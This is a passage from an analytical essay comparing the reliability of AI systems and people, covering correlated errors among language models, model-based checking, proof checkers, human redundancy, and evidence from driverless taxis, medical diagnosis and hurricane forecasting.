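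Models also fail on the same open-ended questions, which have no tempting wrong option to choose. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. This would practically never have happened if the models had failed independently. Even a calculation that included the measured correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Errors in the answer key could also explain some of these shared failures, because a wrong key makes every model look wrong.

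Chen also shows why measuring the overlap between pairs of models isn't enough. Suppose three models each fail two questions out of four, and each pair has exactly one failure in common. If all three share the same failure, a majority vote gets three questions right. If each pair fails together on a different question, the vote gets only one right. The pairwise overlap is the same in both cases, but a perfect selector among the models' answers could get all four questions right only in the second, because in the first no model answers the shared question correctly.

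In Chen's experiments, no practical method of choosing among models came close to always picking one with the right answer. On a set of easier questions, the best single model scored 92.3%, and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. Four programs that tried to predict which model to trust gained almost nothing, because the wording of a question gave little indication of which model would get it right.

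If errors have a common cause, adding more voters eventually stops helping. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for yes-or-no questions on which all the models are equally accurate:

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Here e is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden factors that lead the models to err. On the mathematics problems, Chen estimated this kind of correlation at 0.78. With that value and an error rate of 10%, even combining an unlimited number of models would give a wrong answer 7.3% of the time. Von Neumann's three independent machines reduced a 10% error rate to 2.8%.

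Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. On one benchmark, wrong answers fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions. The largest fall was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, where the varied groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and left 5.5 more unanswered. That result is better for a user who can pass unanswered questions to someone else.

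### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Correlated errors matter even when nobody takes a vote, because one model may do the same job in many places. Suppose 1,000 firms must each apply the same 100 new tax rules. In one case, each firm has its own bookkeeper, who independently misunderstands 2% of the rules. In the other, every firm uses a copy of the same model, and all the copies misunderstand the same 1% of the rules.

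The bookkeepers make about 2,000 errors in total, spread over all the rules, so roughly 20 firms get any given rule wrong. The copies make 1,000 errors, all on one rule, which every firm gets wrong. For any given rule, the chance that all 1,000 copies get it wrong is 1%, while the chance that all 1,000 bookkeepers do is 0.02^1000, or about one in 10^1699.

If every error does equal damage, the copies are better because they do half as much in total. But damage sometimes grows faster than the number of errors. A tax office can sort out 20 wrong returns in a week, while 1,000 may hold up everyone's refunds for months. The copies' error is also harder to notice. A bookkeeper who is unsure can ask a colleague at another firm and will probably find that they disagree, whereas another copy would only confirm the mistake. Once somebody finds it, though, a single correction fixes it at every firm.

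In practice, bookkeepers aren't fully independent, since many read the same guidance and took the same courses. Copies of an AI system don't always give the same answer, and different firms may give them different instructions. This makes the contrast less extreme, but the copies could still have a lower average error rate than bookkeepers and be much more likely to all fail together.

### Models that check models

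Instead of voting, one model can check another's work. Developers already use models to grade test answers and monitor other models. The danger is that the checker will approve a false statement because it makes the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

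where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, they accept 5%, so the checker misses ten times as many errors although neither model has become less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with publicly available weights. They measured a correlation of 0.25 between the models' written verdicts, which in this example would mean that both models accept about 2.1% of false claims. In the tests, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

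The researchers also used simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell to 9.1% because the classifiers were more accurate, though their errors were no more independent. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Making a checker more accurate may therefore help more than choosing one from a different model family.

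A panel of checkers adds little if its members share their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five best small models it had tested as judges and tried all ten possible panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which cost a third as much.

Checking for consistency can expose some errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one is consistent, so the test misses the error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and in six of those pairs they both accept the true claim too. The test exposes those six shared errors but misses the other four,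 which look like agreement on the truth.

### Checks that don't depend on judgement

The best checks do not rely on another model's opinion. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic has posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

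A proof checker is a conventional program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It needs no information about why the proof works or how anyone found it. A model can try thousands of bad ideas on the way to a proof, and the checker will reject every argument with a gap in it. The essay on Irving's website describes a very similar process, with loose exploration first and strict correction afterwards.

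A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking. If it doesn't, the checker may correctly accept a proof of something else. But reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking a whole proof by hand.

Most judgements have no equivalent of a proof checker, although parts of them may. Manrique and colleagues tested models that had to answer from memory, without searching the web, and found that only about half of the legal provisions cited in longer answers were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. A program connected to an official database could catch every citation of a law that doesn't exist. Whether a real law applies to a client's case is harder to check, and lawyers may disagree about it.

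The claim that a machine could correct its own errors is stronger in some fields than in others, because the ability to check answers varies greatly. In formal mathematics, the claim already looks right. But if a machine advises a client to settle a lawsuit and the client does, the result of going to court may never be known, which leaves nothing to correct the advice against.

### How people catch one another's errors

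People use redundancy too. Airliners have two pilots, surgical teams work through checklists, and patients ask for second opinions. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as both a debit and a credit, so if a clerk miscopies one of them, the totals no longer match. But it won't reveal a wrong amount entered on both sides.

These methods can make ordinary people very reliable. Suppose two clerks, each with a 2% chance of error, enter the same figure separately, and a program compares the results. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.04% of the time, which matches the error rate that HEART gives for completely familiar tasks. The program will still catch many of those errors because the clerks will have typed different wrong figures. The gain shrinks if both clerks read the same smudged receipt, or if the second clerk only glances at the first one's work and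 assumes it is right.

Manrique and colleagues used several stages of human review to build their legal test. Students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions. A legal assistant checked each question, a specialist in that area of law reviewed it, and the two then decided together whether to keep it. They dropped 42 questions, and 93% of those they kept had at least one edit. Many of the edits may have been stylistic. In most areas only one specialist reviewed the questions, so some errors probably remain. But judging the team by its first drafts would underestimate its reliability.

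Comparisons between people and machines often leave out the checks people use to catch each other's errors. A machine that takes four votes on every step should be compared with an office where a second clerk re-enters the figures, not with a tired clerk working alone.

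## Where machines and people have been compared

Few published comparisons of machines and people account for the tools and checks that each normally uses. Driving illustrates most of the ways such comparisons can go wrong, because police have recorded human crashes for decades and driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to be compared with human drivers.

### What makes a comparison fair

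A comparison should give machines and people the same cases and the same information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile. Using the national average instead would mix differences in driving skill with differences in how hard the streets are to drive.

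A fair comparison also has to count the same events as errors for machines and people. Driverless-car companies must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, however slight, while records of human crashes come mainly from the police. The American road safety agency NHTSA estimates that most crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police. Comparing the raw totals would make the side with more complete records look less safe.

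The comparison also depends on whether an analyst counts crashes or crashed cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed car for every 100 miles driven. If a driverless taxi goes 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car, the taxi company records one crash in 100 miles, because it counts only its own mileage. Compared with the human figure of one crash in 200 miles, the taxi seems twice as dangerous. If the analyst counts crashed cars per mile for both, the rates are equal.

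Severity matters as much as frequency. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour, which usually means a dent or a scratch. A count that weighted these collisions the same as ones that break someone's leg would be a poor measure of safety.

Serious errors are often rare, so measuring their rate takes many trials. If a system has no failures in n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles. If a system makes a fatal mistake in one case out of 1,000, a test of 56 cases has only about a 5% chance of including such a mistake.

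Finally, a comparison should give both people and machines their usual tools and colleagues. Doctors, for example, look things up and refer patients to specialists. A machine's performance also depends on its tools, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

### Jobs shaped around people

*Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) argues that AI researchers underestimate how reliable people are because AI tests measure average performance, while jobs such as driving depend on avoiding the worst outcomes. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion ends in a death. By comparison, the best programs for reading handwritten digits made about one error in 1,000, and a text model built for reliability made about one in 33,000.

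Vance offered these as rough estimates, but they also measure different things. Every misread digit counts as an error, whereas a driver's error counts only if nobody corrects it in time and the design of the car and road doesn't prevent a death. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, or once in 10,000 decisions. If one in a million of those mistakes kills someone, that gives the death rate Vance used. Crashes are far more common than deaths. In 2022, American vehicles were in 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one for every 30 million decisions.

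Several of Vance's readers argued that much of this reliability comes from the roads, vehicles and procedures that people have improved over generations. Surgery, for example, used to kill many more patients. One reader described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because the joystick made it easier to give an extreme input by accident. Another replied that it doesn't matter where the reliability comes from, and that if people can work safely within these arrangements and AI can't, employers should keep the people.

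A broader objection from the same discussion is that people tend to abandon or redesign jobs they can't do reliably, so the jobs that exist are a biased sample. For example, out of 100 possible jobs, people might do 50 reliably and a machine might also do 50, with only 25 in common. If only the 50 jobs that suit people exist, people will be reliable at all of them and the machine at half, even though the two are equally capable overall.

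This is a good reason not to conclude from existing jobs that people are more reliable in general. It matters less to an employer, who needs an existing job done. The bias may also be modest, since people can learn to do many kinds of work reliably. AI benchmarks are biased too, because researchers prefer tasks that software can score.

### Driverless cars

Engineers designed roads, signs and traffic rules for human drivers, so any bias from job selection should favour people here. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

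| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and Waymo may have been lucky. But even if the long-run average for this distance were nine, about the highest consistent with observing three, the reduction would still be around 85%. Deaths are too rare to judge separately. At Vance's rate, a fleet no safer than people would average 2.7 deaths over 271 million miles and would have none about 7% of the time.

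The size of the improvement depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96% and single-vehicle injury crashes by 97%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure would include human drivers hitting its taxis from behind, which a taxi can do little to prevent.

Waymo produces these figures itself, but its crash reports are public and its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. The latest appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, according to Waymo. Over almost five times that distance, the reductions are now 93% and 86%.

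In this comparison, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage. But it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, so a few cases may be missing.

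The results also cover a limited range of driving. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the taxis use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Human drivers can drive in unfamiliar towns and through snowstorms. Waymo adjusts for where its taxis drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night.

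The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and some who drive old cars without modern safety features. One of Vance's readers argued that driverless cars should instead be compared with a rested driver who is watching the road. Another answered that if driverless cars replace all human drivers, they should be compared with the average. The average is the right standard for predicting how many people will be hurt, but a comparison with attentive drivers is a better test of premise 3 because it would show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding fatigue and distraction.

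Waymo has a model of an attentive, sober driver, which it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't calculate a crash rate for this driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If attentive, sober drivers had only a fifth as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer than they do. So unless these drivers are extremely safe, part of Waymo's advantage must come from something besides attention and sobriety, perhaps from sensors that cover every direction at once or from more cautious driving. Crash counts can't show how much each of these causes contributes.

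Waymo's record has made part of Vance's argument out of date. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is one for every 90 million miles, or one for every nine billion decisions at 100 decisions per mile. Average human drivers on the same streets would have one for every 470 million decisions. Vance expected machines to reach this standard eventually, but thought that each additional nine of reliability would take about as much engineering work as the last. He also pointed out that the self-driving systems of 2022 combined several models within a larger framework, instead of using one model trained to do everything.

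### Medical diagnosis

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. In simulations of very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test worked. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. The doctor or machine starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases only the information requested. If someone orders a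 test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

Another model compares each final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay much the same. A 3 means the right general kind of disease with a major error, and a 1 means a diagnosis likely to lead to harmful care. Both count as wrong in the headline percentages, so those percentages don't show which side made the more dangerous mistakes.

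MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, wrongly settled on antibiotic poisoning and ordered brain scans, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel suspected a poison from inside the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and confirming the diagnosis brought the total cost to $795.

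In the earlier study, 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists worked without their usual help from search engines and colleagues, because the published answers were online. They were right 20% of the time. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), doctors in the *Science* study could consult reference material; they were right 36% of the time. The studies may differ in other ways, but this suggests that access to references makes doctors much more accurate.

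Neither study included specialists, although a generalist would normally refer such patients to one. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system that knows every branch of medicine should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. For a patient in a large city hospital, the fair comparison is surely with the team. In a village with one doctor and no specialist within reach, the published comparison is closer to the real choice.

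Fatigue probably explains little of the gap. Each doctor completed about 36 cases and may have tired a little, but they had no time limit and spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to breadth of knowledge, because no doctor can master every speciality. The underlying model matters more than the panel. In the earlier study, o3 was right 78.6% of the time by itself and 81.9% with the panel, though weaker models gained more. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* study also came from stronger underlying models.

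None of the patients in the *New England Journal* cases was healthy, so those cases can't show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. Suppose one patient in 1,000 with a cough has a certain rare disease, and a system detects it every time but also diagnoses it in 2% of the others. It would give about 20 patients the wrong diagnosis for each one it correctly identified. The emergency cases are more typical, so their result is more relevant to everyday medicine, even though the gap is smaller. But both tests were simulations. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), they did not establish whether patients would do better, and Microsoft plans a hospital study.

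In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported testing an OpenAI model on real cases from the hospital's emergency department, at three stages between arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a less favourable study from the same month. Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases a patient might have. Doctors use that list early on to decide what to test for. A model that goes straight to the most likely disease may do well on a scored test but overlook a less likely one that needs urgent treatment.

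### Hurricane forecasts

Job selection has less influence in hurricane forecasting, because nobody can change a storm to make it easier to forecast. Forecasts are also easy to check against the path the storm took.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for two seasons. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami broadcaster Local 10, compared the errors in the two sets of forecasts up to September 6. The model predicted storm tracks more accurately in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it ranked first for storm tracks and the official forecast ranked second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

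Forecasters at the center produce the official forecast by studying many computer models, including DeepMind's, and then adjusting the result. The comparison is therefore between DeepMind's model and people who can see its forecast. If the forecasters had copied the model's track every time, their average error this season would have been smaller.

Forecasters have a reason not to copy the computer models. The models can change their predictions sharply every 6 or 12 hours, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steady forecast. Suppose the latest run moves a storm's predicted landfall 100 miles east, and the forecaster moves hers only 50. If the model is right, she is 50 miles out, but if the next run moves the landfall back, she has avoided prompting an evacuation of the wrong towns. The center accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for consistency.

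For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its early forecasts swung widely. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the data, thought it had settled on the right track sooner. On this evidence, the model is more accurate but less consistent than the forecasters, and consistency is also part of reliability.

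The model's advantage also shrinks when it predicts a storm's strength rather than its track. Its strength forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and both did worse than a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. Another learned system, from the European weather centre, predicted tracks well in 2025 but was worse at predicting strength than a simple forecast based on past averages, and it consistently underestimated how strong storms would be. Its developers added a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the previous year's storms.

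The most likely explanation for DeepMind's success is more data. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of almost 5,000 storms, far more than a forecaster could study in a career. The task is also narrow, with a numerical answer and a reliable record of what happened. Fatigue seems a poor explanation for the forecasters' larger errors, because DeepMind's model also predicted storm tracks better than the other publicly available computer models, which don't get tired.

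### How much computation the machines used

If reliability came from brain-scale computation, the systems that beat people should use at least as much computation as a brain does. A rough comparison is possible for two of them.

DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Recent TPUs are rated at roughly 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on the generation and number format. A single forecast therefore takes at most as much computation as a brain does in 12 seconds to five minutes, using Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The system now makes 1,000 forecasts for each storm to see how widely they vary. For all 1,000, the upper limit is between three hours and three and a half days of brain computation, a range that includes the length of a forecaster's shift.

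More computation doesn't reliably make weather models more accurate. Google DeepMind's model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres wide, a grid the company describes as 100 times coarser than those of traditional models. It still did impressively well at predicting the strength of storms compared with specialised physics-based models that need far more computing power. The company says this surprised scientists, and that it is still an open question how the model is so accurate at this resolution.

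For diagnosis, Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the earlier version of MAI-DxO at about 15 cents per case. If a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s rents for $3 an hour, 15 cents pays for three minutes. The doctors spent 12 minutes on each case, so their brains had about four times as much computation available, but they got far fewer cases right. This is a very rough estimate, since companies can charge more or less than the computation costs them.

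Neither figure includes training, during which both systems acquired their knowledge. But premise 2 is about how fast a machine runs, and a machine can evidently beat people at some tasks while running far more slowly than a brain. The simple formulas that predicted better than clinicians are an example.
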